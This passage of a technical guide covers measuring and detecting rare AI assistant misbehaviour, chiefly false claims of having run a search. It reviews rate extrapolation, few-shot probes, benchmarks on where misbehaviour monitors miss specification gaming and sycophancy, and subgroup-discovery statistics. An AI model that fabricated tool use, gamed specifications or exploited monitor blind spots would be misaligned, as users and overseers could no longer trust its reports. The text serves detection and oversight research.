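2. **Locate.** Measure how far the outputs have moved from the original model's at each strength. This needs no labels. Use it to choose a strength where failures should be common but the trend has not yet flattened.
3. **Estimate.** Label one batch at that strength. Count the failures, and use their token probabilities to calculate how quickly each one becomes more likely as the strength increases. The average over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.

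The last step needs only one batch because the slope comes from the failures themselves. The estimate is then:

rate at the target = rate in the batch × exp(slope × (target strength − batch strength))

On this scale, the original model has a strength of 0 and the fine-tuned one −1. In the password example, the chosen strength was 4.5, which is 5.5 away from the fine-tuned model, and 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

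For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. They also compared ALE with a version of Angell and colleagues' method, importance sampling, adapted to the same family of altered models. For short pieces of code, importance sampling was typically off by a factor of 1.19 and ALE by 1.36, but importance sampling needed about four times as many labels.

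For longer functions, importance sampling sometimes failed badly. In one case its estimate was 1.6% of the true rate, while ALE's was 31% too high. The amplified model failed often, but none of its failures matched the programs the fine-tuned model wrote when it failed, and importance sampling can only reweight failures that appear in the batch. ALE also made large errors, with one estimate five times the true rate and another about an eighth of it. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, and short coding tasks.

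The mismatch can also be a problem for training data. For two of the 12 longer targets, the amplified batch contained none of the failing programs seen in direct sampling. A detector trained on either batch could miss those failures despite having many positive examples.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the original model. The method repeatedly cuts a finished text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours rare outcomes. Combining samples taken with different amounts of bias gives an estimate of the real probability. The paper demonstrates this on a tiny model of children's stories, estimating how often the model writes something very hard to read. To apply the method to false search claims, a team would probably need a graded score to steer the sampling.

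### Training on one to ten positives

Making more positives may matter less if the detector can learn from very few. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this with probes on two tasks. One was to recognise spam in the Enron email collection from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and the other was to recognise dishonest replies by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark. They compared two ways of training with the same positives:

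- **Balanced:** as many negatives as positives, so three positives go with three negatives.
- **Imbalanced:** all the available negatives, which meant 1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK.

The imbalanced probes did better when positives were scarce. The table shows their average advantage for the five probes with the highest AUROC, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Gain in AUROC, 1–10 positives | Gain in recall, 1–10 positives | Gain in AUROC, 50–150 positives | Gain in recall, 50–150 positives |
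|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| SMS spam (not in training) | 0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

This result is useful because ordinary negatives take almost no effort to collect. With only a handful of positives, the extra negatives help the probe learn what normal text looks like. The advantage in AUROC nearly disappears once there are 50 or more positives. It also transferred poorly from emails to text messages, where recall was slightly worse even with few positives.

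Tyagi and Heimersheim then added generated spam to sets of one to ten real examples. For the five strongest probes, it worked best to add one generated email for each real one, doubling the number of positives. This raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives would have. Performance fell at ten and twenty times the original number of positives, especially for probes with very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

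Probes that compare an email's activations with the average for each class got much worse with more generated text, perhaps because near-copies pulled the spam average away from real spam. Probes that use a sparse set of learned features kept improving, even with twenty times as many positives. On text messages, three to five times as many positives tended to help, but larger increases did not help consistently.

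Several choices probably made these tasks easier than those a deployed detector would face. Spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and the experiment excluded emails that Gemma misclassified when asked directly. The averages also cover the probes that performed best, and a team with three positive examples could not identify those probes in advance.

The test sets were also balanced, so they don't show how poor precision would be for a rare behaviour. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 55 false alerts for every true one if the behaviour occurred in 0.02% of cases.

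### Easy misbehaviour and harder kinds

Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as insecure code, are easy to produce in bulk. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a detector on these kinds helps it recognise others that are harder to produce. Their benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task. The pairs cover safety violations, sycophancy (going along with a user or a misleading cue) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole to appear successful).

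For the sycophancy pairs, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the misleading cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it, which excludes ordinary mistakes. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model had exploited the task.

They built a separate training set of 153,581 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a detector. Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure code the detector missed from 59% to zero, with few false alarms, but this detector missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers reduced misses almost everywhere, but only because the detector flagged so many responses, including 64% to 93% of the harmless ones.

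Training on all the data, more than 150,000 examples, did not make the detector better at catching the subtler kind of gaming. It missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Part of the increase could come from a change in threshold, since false alarms also fell overall. The detector gives only yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether its ranking of outputs got worse.

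Two differences may help explain why Storf and colleagues' written scenarios succeeded despite this result. Storf and colleagues only chose prompts for a capable model, whereas Yang and colleagues changed a small model's weights. Storf and colleagues had also checked that their test tasks fitted the definition they used to write the training scenarios. Examples of invented citations would probably be a poor substitute for examples of false search claims, even though both are fabrications.

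### Artificial faults in images

Artificial positives can fail in the same way for images. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) tested artificial defects on images of industrial containers. A classifier trained only on these defects reached an AUROC of 0.70, while one trained with 10% of the real defects reached 0.88. On a standard texture benchmark, the two approaches scored 0.995 and 0.994, so the problem was not visible there. Artificial defects were more useful in methods that mainly learn what a normal image looks like, which reached 0.87 to 0.90.

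How an image was processed can also reveal its label. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes datasets in which image size or compression format predicts whether a picture is real. One remedy is to pass real pictures through a generator's reconstruction step, so that real and artificial pictures match in content and size. A team building a detector for six-fingered hands could use an editing tool to add a finger to a hand, and also to redraw the same hand with five fingers, so that both pictures carry traces of editing.

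### A procedure for a small set of positives

With 75 real false search claims, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Set aside real positives for testing before generating anything.** It might keep 50 for the test and use 25 for training. Rewrites of the 50 must stay out of the training set, or the test will partly measure memory.
2. **Pair each training positive with matched negatives.** One has the same reply, but the log shows that the search ran. Another has the same log with no search, but the reply doesn't claim one. A detector that looks only for the claim will fail on the first, and one that looks only for a missing search will fail on the second.
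3. **Put generated text in both classes.** In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment, all the generated emails were spam, so the generator's style predicted the label. Having the same model rewrite some negatives removes that clue.
4. **Cap the synthetic share.** One generated positive for each real one is a sensible start, although the evidence for it comes from sets of ten or fewer. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) likewise warns that the risk of learning source-specific signals grows with the share of synthetic images. The team can hold out a few of the 25 real positives at a time, along with their rewrites, and raise the cap only if the detector finds more of them.
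5. **Add thousands of ordinary negatives.** Errors on positives should count for more in training, so that the negatives don't swamp them.
6. **Run the detector on generated negatives that it has not seen.** If it flags these much more often than comparable real ones, it has probably learned the generator's style, and the team should reduce the synthetic share or vary how it makes the examples.

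## Searching recorded metadata for subgroups where the behaviour occurs

A team that has found a few dozen false search claims can check whether they cluster in particular subgroups, using metadata already in the logs, such as the model version and the tools the assistant used. Subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining, automates this search by looking for groups that are "sufficiently large and statistically unusual" (Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues, 2004, *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD*).

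Suppose the team has labelled 4,000 turns and found 80 false search claims. That is a rate of 2%, a hundred times the behaviour's prevalence, because the team chose turns that were likely to contain one. Three subgroups stand out:

- The assistant opened the browser in 1,000 turns, and 50 of these are positives.
- In 100 of those browser turns the user asked for arithmetic, and 30 of these are positives.
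- Four of those 100 turns are in Portuguese, and three of these are positives.

If the log doesn't record whether a user asked for arithmetic, someone has to create that attribute first. The team should also leave out any attribute that forms part of the label. For example, a turn is a positive only if no matching search ran, so the subgroup "number of searches = 0" would have a raised rate by definition.

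The way the team chose the turns can also create false patterns. If Portuguese turns were more likely to enter the sample after a user complained, the behaviour would look more common in Portuguese than it is. If the team knows each turn's chance of selection, it can correct for this with the same weights it uses to estimate prevalence.

### Why combinations multiply

Search methods usually arrange the possible subgroups in layers, forming a lattice. The top layer is the whole sample. The next layer holds the subgroups defined by one metadata value, such as all browser turns, and the layer below that holds those defined by two. A subgroup's parents are the subgroups one layer up that contain it. For example, browser turns asking for arithmetic have two parents, all browser turns and all arithmetic turns.

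Adding a condition can only remove turns, so the numbers of turns and positives stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. The rate of the behaviour can rise or fall.

The number of possible subgroups grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 subgroups with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are about 60 million (6¹⁰ − 1), because each attribute can take any of its five values or be left open. Most would be too small to be useful in a sample of 4,000 turns. If the values were evenly spread, a subgroup with three conditions would contain 32 turns and fewer than one positive on average.

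A search therefore needs limits. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) allows at most three conditions per subgroup in its experiments. It also stops adding conditions to a subgroup once that subgroup is significantly worse than average or too small. On a set of census records, these two rules cut the number of candidate subgroups from 63,861 to 29,079.

Small subgroups are less of a problem when the team can generate examples on demand instead of relying on the turns in old logs. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for combinations of objects and attributes that image generators get wrong. It turns each combination into a prompt and generates several images from it, for example 25.

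### Lift, coverage and two other scores

Four scores are useful for comparing subgroups:

lift = rate inside the subgroup − rate outside it

coverage = positives inside / all positives

error ratio = positives inside / negatives inside

weighted relative accuracy = (turns inside / all turns) × (rate inside − overall rate)

The behaviour occurs in 5% of browser turns and 1% of other turns (30 of 3,000), so the lift is 4 percentage points. Weighted relative accuracy is 0.25 × (0.05 − 0.02), or 0.0075.

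| Subgroup | Turns | Positives | Rate | Lift (points) | Coverage | Error ratio | Weighted relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4.0 | 62.5% | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Browser, arithmetic | 100 | 30 | 30% | 28.7 | 37.5% | 0.43 | 0.0070 |
| Browser, arithmetic, Portuguese | 4 | 3 | 75% | 73.1 | 3.75% | 3.00 | 0.0007 |

Weighted relative accuracy is easier to interpret when multiplied by the number of turns in the sample, which gives the number of positives in the subgroup beyond those expected at the overall rate. At the overall rate of 2%, browser turns would contain 20 positives, but they contain 50, an excess of 30. The excess is 28 for arithmetic in the browser and about three for the Portuguese turns. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes the score as a trade-off between how general a rule is and how much it raises the rate.

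Coverage and the error ratio come from *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025), a study of which of a language model's weaknesses are worth teaching to its users. Stringham and colleagues argue that both scores are necessary. A broad description such as "complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also cover many questions the model answers correctly. A subgroup with a high error ratio may account for too few errors to matter.

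They counted a subgroup as worth teaching if the model was wrong at least a third of the time (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They applied this to 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with one of 49 curriculum standards. One standard met the threshold for GPT-4o and contained 11.2% of its errors. Five met it for GPT-3.5 Turbo and contained 37.6% of its errors. On a set of harder maths questions, every subject met the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the subject labels did little to narrow down where it failed.

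An error ratio cutoff of 0.5 would be too strict for most rare behaviours. It would reject the subgroup of arithmetic in the browser, which has an error ratio of 0.43 but a rate 15 times the average. Stringham and colleagues accept that rare failures may need a lower cutoff.

### Size against purity

Weighted relative accuracy ranks browser turns slightly above the arithmetic subgroup, but this is misleading because nearly all of the browser subgroup's excess positives come from arithmetic turns. The other 900 browser turns contain 20 positives, a rate of 2.2%, which is barely above the sample's 2%. A team that collected browser turns of every kind would waste most of its labels.

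Ranking by rate alone would be worse, because the Portuguese subgroup would come first. It has three positives in four turns, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 19% to 99%. That result would be very unlikely at the sample's 2% rate, but we already know that the rate for browser arithmetic is 30%. At that rate, a random set of four turns contains at least three positives about 8% of the time. If the 100 arithmetic turns were split evenly among 25 languages, about two languages would have at least three positives by chance, so there is no good evidence that Portuguese matters.

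Any single score fixes one trade-off between size and purity in advance. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that weighting by size also doesn't remove the noise in small samples. They simulated a real subgroup and a larger one that was no different from the rest of the data. With 30 examples from the real subgroup, a size-weighted score ranked the larger one first more than 20% of the time.

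They propose finding the most unusual subgroup at each minimum size instead. Of the three subgroups in the table, browser turns would be the most unusual at a minimum size of 1,000, and arithmetic in the browser would be at a minimum of 100. The team can then see how much purity it loses by requiring a larger subgroup.

Their theory also shows a weakness of searching for a single combination of values. They assume that the data divide into regions and that the outcome has the same distribution throughout each region. They then prove that a best subgroup of a given minimum size can be built from whole regions and part of at most one more. For false search claims, such a subgroup might be "browser turns asking for arithmetic, or any turn during a search outage", and a lattice search would have to find its two parts separately. Their own program did best on average across 19 datasets, but the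 outcomes in those experiments were continuous quantities, not rare yes-or-no labels.

### How SliceFinder works

SliceFinder and SliceLine, two lattice searches that later work still uses or builds on, look for data on which a model makes unusually large errors. To search for a behaviour instead, a team can replace the error with 1 for each positive example and 0 for each negative one.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed SliceFinder to return a short list of large subgroups that people can easily understand. It measures the difference between a subgroup and the rest of the data by an effect size:

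effect size = √2 × (average inside − average outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For yes-or-no labels with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which gives effect sizes of 0.24 for browser turns, 0.86 for arithmetic in the browser and 2.27 for the Portuguese turns.

The lattice search has five steps:

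1. Sort numerical attributes into ranges, and put rare values of other attributes into a single "other" group.
2. Calculate the effect size of every subgroup with one condition. Keep those that reach a chosen minimum as candidates, and set the others aside.
3. Test the candidates for statistical significance, taking larger subgroups first. The test is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different sizes and variances. SliceFinder adjusts it for the number of tests.
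4. Report the significant subgroups, and set aside those that fail.
5. Add one condition to each subgroup that was set aside, skip any that fall inside a reported one, and repeat until the list is long enough or no subgroups remain.

Skipping the parts of a reported subgroup keeps the list short, but makes the result depend heavily on the minimum effect size. At a minimum of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, browser turns fall short, so the search continues to the arithmetic turns among them. If the minimum is 0.2, the search reports browser turns as a whole and stops there. The user can change the minimum with a slider, and would need to do so here.

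Chung and colleagues tested the lattice search by flipping labels at random in chosen parts of a dataset and checking whether it found those parts. It was more accurate than a decision tree, which splits the data into groups that can't overlap. Clustering similar examples did much worse than either. In census data, the lattice search found that an income classifier did badly on a subgroup of 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. One of the decision tree's top five subgroups contained only five people, with an effect size of 1.07.

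On 1/128 of the census data, SliceFinder still found most of the subgroups it found in the full data. Sampling would be a poor way to save time when the behaviour is rare, because 1/128 of the 4,000 turns would usually contain one positive or none.

### How SliceLine works

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise SliceFinder for potentially hiding the worst subgroups inside larger ones. Their method finds the subgroups with the highest scores anywhere in the lattice, including overlapping ones. The score is:

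score = α × (rate inside / overall rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all turns / turns inside − 1)

The first part raises the score of subgroups with a high rate, and the second lowers the score of small subgroups. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The whole sample always scores zero. By default, a subgroup must also contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. For 4,000 turns the minimum is 40, which rules out the Portuguese subgroup.

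At α = 0.95, the value used in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, browser turns score 1.3 and arithmetic in the browser scores 11.4. The two scores are equal at about α = 0.74, and browser turns score higher below that. At α = 0.5, both scores are negative, so SliceLine would report neither. A team should try several values of α before concluding that its metadata contain nothing of interest.

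SliceLine avoids checking most of the lattice by calculating the best score that a subgroup's descendants could reach. No descendant can have more turns or more positives than the subgroup. Suppose 200 turns involve the same file format and contain two of the 80 positives. A descendant that kept both positives would score at most −1.4, so the search can discard all the descendants without counting their turns or positives. At α = 0.95, the same calculation rules out every subgroup with four or fewer of the 80 positives.

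The full procedure is:

1. Count the turns and positives for every single value, and drop values that have too few turns or no positives.
2. Combine the surviving subgroups to make the next layer, and remove duplicates.
3. Use each new subgroup's parents to work out its greatest possible size and score. Drop it if it must be too small, can't score above zero, can't beat the current best list, or has a parent that the search has already dropped.
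4. Count the turns and positives in the subgroups that remain, and update the best list.
5. Continue to the next layer until no candidates remain or the search reaches a chosen limit.

Requiring a minimum subgroup size can eliminate most candidates. In one day of data from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 75.6 million single values were common enough to keep. The search then covered combinations of up to six values in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Datasets with many overlapping attributes were harder, and for some of them Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at combinations of three or four values. If the search stops early, the subgroups it lists are the best only among combinations up to that length.

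SliceLine is still in use, and *Sliceline* (de Daran, 2025) documents a Python version. Other recent tools make the search more interactive. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) uses a faster approximate search and lets analysts re-rank the subgroups by rate, coverage or other measures. One of its examples is a search for patterns in prompts that provoke unsafe replies from language models. However, *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) lists language models as an open problem for this kind of analysis, partly because it is unclear which attributes to use for generated text.

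### How chance produces convincing subgroups

A high score doesn't show that a pattern is real. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026) uses weighted relative accuracy to find rules in models of chemical reactions, and warns that a positive score is not a test of significance.

Suppose the team tests 40 independent subgroups, none of which has any real connection to false search claims. If each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is:

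1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average there will be two false findings. Real subgroups overlap, so their tests are not independent and the exact figure will differ, but false findings remain a problem.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 40 subgroups then needs a p-value below 0.00125, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real connection. The correction makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can miss many real subgroups.

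The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the average share of findings that are false, called the false discovery rate, to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with q × r / (number of tests). It then accepts every subgroup up to the last rank that meets its limit. Here is an invented example with 40 tests and q = 10%:

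| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0125 |

If every later p-value is also above its limit, the procedure accepts the first four subgroups. It accepts the third, even though that subgroup's p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth meets its limit. The Bonferroni correction would accept only the first.

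The number of tests has to include every subgroup the team could have picked, not just the ones that looked promising. This is difficult for a lattice search, which may consider thousands of candidates and stop at an unpredictable point. SliceFinder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance of error probability, uses some on each test and adds some back after each significant result. It doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance.

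Sagadeeva and Boehm leave out such corrections. They argue that false findings are unlikely because SliceLine returns a short list of fairly large subgroups, which people then inspect. This is not very reassuring, since a short list chosen from thousands of candidates contains the ones whose scores chance raised the most.

### Checking candidates with shuffled decoys

JANUS, a procedure from Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimates how large a lift chance can produce by creating meaningless subgroups on purpose. It works as follows:

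1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the user asked for arithmetic", and split the labelled examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Calculate each property's lift on the discovery set.
3. Make decoys. Each decoy is a copy of one property with its yes and no values shuffled among the examples. The subgroup stays the same size, but any remaining link to the errors is luck.
4. Choose the smallest lift at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%. Lifts in either direction count.
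5. Recalculate the lift of each surviving property on the holdout set. Confirm it if both groups are large enough, the lift has the same direction and it is at least ten percentage points.

The estimate in the fourth step is:

estimated false share = (number of properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / properties that pass

Suppose there are 40 properties and 1,000 decoys, and five properties and ten decoys have a lift of at least six points. We would expect 40/1,000 × 10 = 0.4 properties to pass by luck, which is 8% of the five that passed. This is acceptable. If we lower the threshold to four points and eight properties and 30 decoys pass, the estimate rises to 15%, which is too high.

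Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, and half of the 160 questions required a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties on the list. Five involved the long chain, alone or combined with something else, so they were one pattern. The sixth was having the necessary rows near the end of their tables, which was associated with a lower error rate.

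The main effect, the lift for long chains, was 67 points on the discovery set but 48 on the holdout set. Choosing a subgroup because it looks extreme tends to exaggerate its lift, and measuring the lift on new examples removes that bias.

JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks. It tested seven properties on 150 MuSiQue questions, which require several facts to answer, and 41 properties on 115 LongBench v2 questions, which involve long documents. SliceLine, however, returned subgroups with high error rates, 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. The MuSiQue figures are less striking because the model's overall error rate there was 44%.

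In a related analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a lift of −36 points on the discovery set, with a p-value of 0.008. The p-value rose to 0.28 after a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for all 34 candidates, and the lift shrank to −5 points on the holdout set.

### What JANUS can miss

The empty results on the public benchmarks are weak evidence that no patterns exist. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property really did raise the error rate, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

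| Simulated audit | Real difference of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups (160 examples) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue (150) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

A real difference had to be about 36 or 37 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed in the first two audits, and about 46 or 47 points in the third, so only very large effects were likely to show up.

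Repantis and colleagues also compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, using the same holdout check. At q = 10%, both confirmed the same six properties in the lookup task and none on the benchmarks. They then shuffled the errors so that every finding would be false. Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed at least one property in 1.4% to 1.6% of these trials, and JANUS did so in 2.6% to 8.5%. JANUS's highest rate was on LongBench v2, where it used 100 decoys for 41 properties. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

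On this evidence, Benjamini–Hochberg with a holdout check is the better default. The decoys have no clear advantage when exact p-values are available, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is superior. The most useful parts of JANUS are the fixed list of candidates and the separate holdout set, which work with either method.

For the false-search case, the team would need three sets of turns, because SliceLine uses the labels to propose subgroups and the turns it searches can't also serve as the discovery or holdout set. If the team splits its 4,000 turns evenly, each set will have about 33 turns with browser arithmetic, ten of them positive. Assuming the table gives the true rates, this subgroup would pass a ten-point minimum on the holdout set about 99% of the time. It does better than the simulated audits because its lift is large and the behaviour is rare elsewhere.

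Browser turns as a whole would almost never pass, and labelling more turns would not help, because their true lift of four points is below the minimum. With a two-point minimum, browser turns would pass about 95% of the time. The team should therefore choose a minimum that suits the behaviour's rate before looking at the holdout labels.

### Collecting and reporting by subgroup

Once the team has confirmed that false search claims are common when the assistant does arithmetic in the browser, it can collect more turns of that kind. At a rate of 30%, it would need to label about 333 turns to find 100 positives, compared with 5,000 at the sample's overall rate. These figures apply only to turns selected the same way as the original sample. In ordinary traffic, both rates would probably be much lower.

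Research on speech recognition suggests that this kind of targeting can work. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, collected extra recordings from the subgroups where a model did worst. This reduced the gaps between subgroups more than choosing recordings at random, by clustering or by looking at individual errors.

In *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a recording belonged to a weak subgroup. This let them select new recordings without using sensitive information about the speakers. Error rates fell by up to 39% on one dataset and up to 16% and 22% on two others. Both studies improved the speech models themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about training detectors.

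As with the filter for search-related wording, part of the labelling budget should still go to traffic outside the arithmetic subgroup, because 50 of the 80 known positives are there.

In 70 of the subgroup's 100 turns, the assistant did arithmetic in the browser without falsely claiming a search. These turns are also useful, as hard negatives, because without them a detector could learn to flag all arithmetic in the browser. It would then catch 37.5% of the positives in the sample, but 70% of its alerts would be false.

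The team should also report the subgroup's rate separately. Suppose the share of turns with browser arithmetic doubles from 2.5% to 5%, and the rates inside and outside the subgroup stay the same. The overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.7%, which might look as though the model had got worse. Separate rates would show that only the mix of requests had changed. They can also reveal a real decline that an average hides. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of testing new versions of language-model systems in which a version fails if its performance drops below a threshold in any subgroup. The team would also need to check the detector's recall in each subgroup.

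### Why a confirmed subgroup does not show a cause

A holdout set can show that a pattern is unlikely to be luck, but it can't show what causes the pattern. For example, most browser arithmetic might happen in a version of the product that instructs the assistant to cite sources. Those instructions, rather than the arithmetic, could be causing the false claims, but the link between arithmetic and false claims would still appear in every new sample from that product.

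A high rate of the behaviour when two conditions are both present also doesn't prove that the conditions act together. Repantis and colleagues confirmed that questions with both a long chain and indirect wording had a high error rate, but the long chain alone could account for much of this. For false search claims, the team would have to compare turns with both the browser and arithmetic, turns with only the browser, turns with only arithmetic, and turns with neither. The table leaves out turns with only arithmetic, so it can't show whether the browser matters.

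To get better evidence, the team could run an experiment, replaying the 100 requests many times with the browser switched off, then with it on but without the instruction to cite sources, and keeping everything else the same. If the false claims stopped only when the instruction was missing, the instruction would be the likely cause. The team can collect examples from the subgroup without knowing the cause, but it would need to know it before trying to fix the problem.

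## Creating metadata for text, images and agent logs

The search in the previous section could single out arithmetic in the browser only because each turn had a tag showing whether the user asked for arithmetic. Ordinary logs record which tools ran, but not what kind of question the user asked.

A team can create the missing attribute by tagging every example with properties it chose in advance, or by letting an algorithm group similar examples and then working out what each group has in common. If the log already separates the examples into groups, such as two versions of a model, the team can compare the model's behaviour across them.

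### Tagging with short programs

Zeno, a subgroup-analysis tool from 2023, lets users write Python functions that compute an attribute for every example. Cabrera and colleagues designed it after interviewing 18 machine-learning practitioners. Ten already built test sets for particular kinds of input but had no standard framework for doing so. The other eight wanted to test their models in more detail.

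Programs take little compute and give consistent results, but relying on them biases metadata towards attributes that are easy to compute. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong et al., 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. Of the 17 kinds of attribute in these projects, 16, such as text length, came from existing annotations or simple code, and only topic needed machine learning.

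Keyword rules also miss indirect wording. In a set of hotel comments, the word "location" appeared in only about 6% of the comments about location. A longer pattern, with words such as "walk" and "neighborhood", found 65%, but Yang and colleagues had to read 30% of the comments about location to write it. A program that tags arithmetic by looking for digits would similarly miss "what does each of us owe?" and would wrongly tag phone numbers.

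### Tagging with models

Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each text. The user supplies a word or phrase, which the tool turns into the question. A large model labels eight examples, and a smaller model uses them as a guide to label the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 subgroups whose members were already known. Its average F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the tags, was 72% in the best automatic version and 76% when a person edited the questions. Tagging 6,000 online comments for one attribute cost about $1.70 automatically and $9.56 with the editing. They estimate that paid annotators would have cost $432.

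The averages include some poor results. For comments that mention men, the best automatic version had an F1 of only 30%. Errors in the reference labels were part of the problem. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that the tool seemed to have tagged wrongly, and judged that 24 of the tags were right.

For images, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also has a model choose the attributes. It shows pairs of images to a version of GPT-4 and asks how they differ, and separately asks what might make the task hard. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including blur and lighting. *HiBug2* fixes a list of permitted values for each attribute before tagging every image. An earlier version had no such list and tagged people's ages as "young", "teens" and "12", which split similar images between subgroups.

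Tagging 10,000 images and searching the tags takes about half an hour. On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 combinations of three attributes on which a small classifier did badly. Some of these may be due to chance, because a combination needed only ten images and an accuracy more than 20 percentage points below average to count. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy on a random set of ten images will fall that far below average about 5% of the time. Adding attributes multiplies the number of subgroups to test, so tests on new attributes need the same corrections for chance as tests on recorded ones.

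The combinations also overlap. After Chen and colleagues trained the classifier further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on that subgroup rose from 50% to 87.5%. Its accuracy also rose slightly on weak subgroups that shared one of those tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated weak subgroups.

### How wrong tags shrink a difference

When an attribute is rare, even a low rate of wrong tags can fill its subgroup with examples that don't belong there. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional wrong tags are unlikely to matter, because a few misplaced images barely change a subgroup's average. This is true when the attribute is common.

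In the previous section's example of 1,000 browser turns, the 100 arithmetic turns contain 30 false search claims and the other 900 contain 20. The rates are 30% and 2.2%, so the true lift within browser turns is 27.8 points. The table shows what a team would see on average with taggers of different quality, if the taggers' mistakes are unrelated to the false claims.

| Arithmetic turns the tagger finds | Other turns it wrongly tags | Turns tagged | Rate among tagged turns | Observed lift (points) |
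|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 30.0% | 27.8 |
| 80% | 1% | 89 | 27.2% | 24.4 |
| 50% | 1% | 59 | 25.8% | 22.1 |
| 80% | 10% | 170 | 15.3% | 12.4 |
| 80% | 30% | 350 | 8.6% | 5.5 |

Missing half of the arithmetic turns does little harm to the lift, although it halves the subgroup. Wrongly tagging a tenth of the other turns cuts the lift by more than half. A general rule gives the same numbers:

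observed lift = true lift × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of tagged turns that have the attribute, and b is the share of untagged turns that lack it. For the tagger that finds 80% of the turns with the attribute and wrongly tags 10% of those without it, a is 80/170 = 0.47 and b is 810/830 = 0.98, so the observed lift is about 45% of the true lift.

SemSlicer's results show the same shrinkage. A toxicity classifier was right on 93.5% of all comments but only 82.8% of those that actually mentioned gay people, a gap of 10.7 points. The gap was 5.7 points for the comments that SemSlicer tagged as mentioning gay people.

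### Correcting for wrong tags

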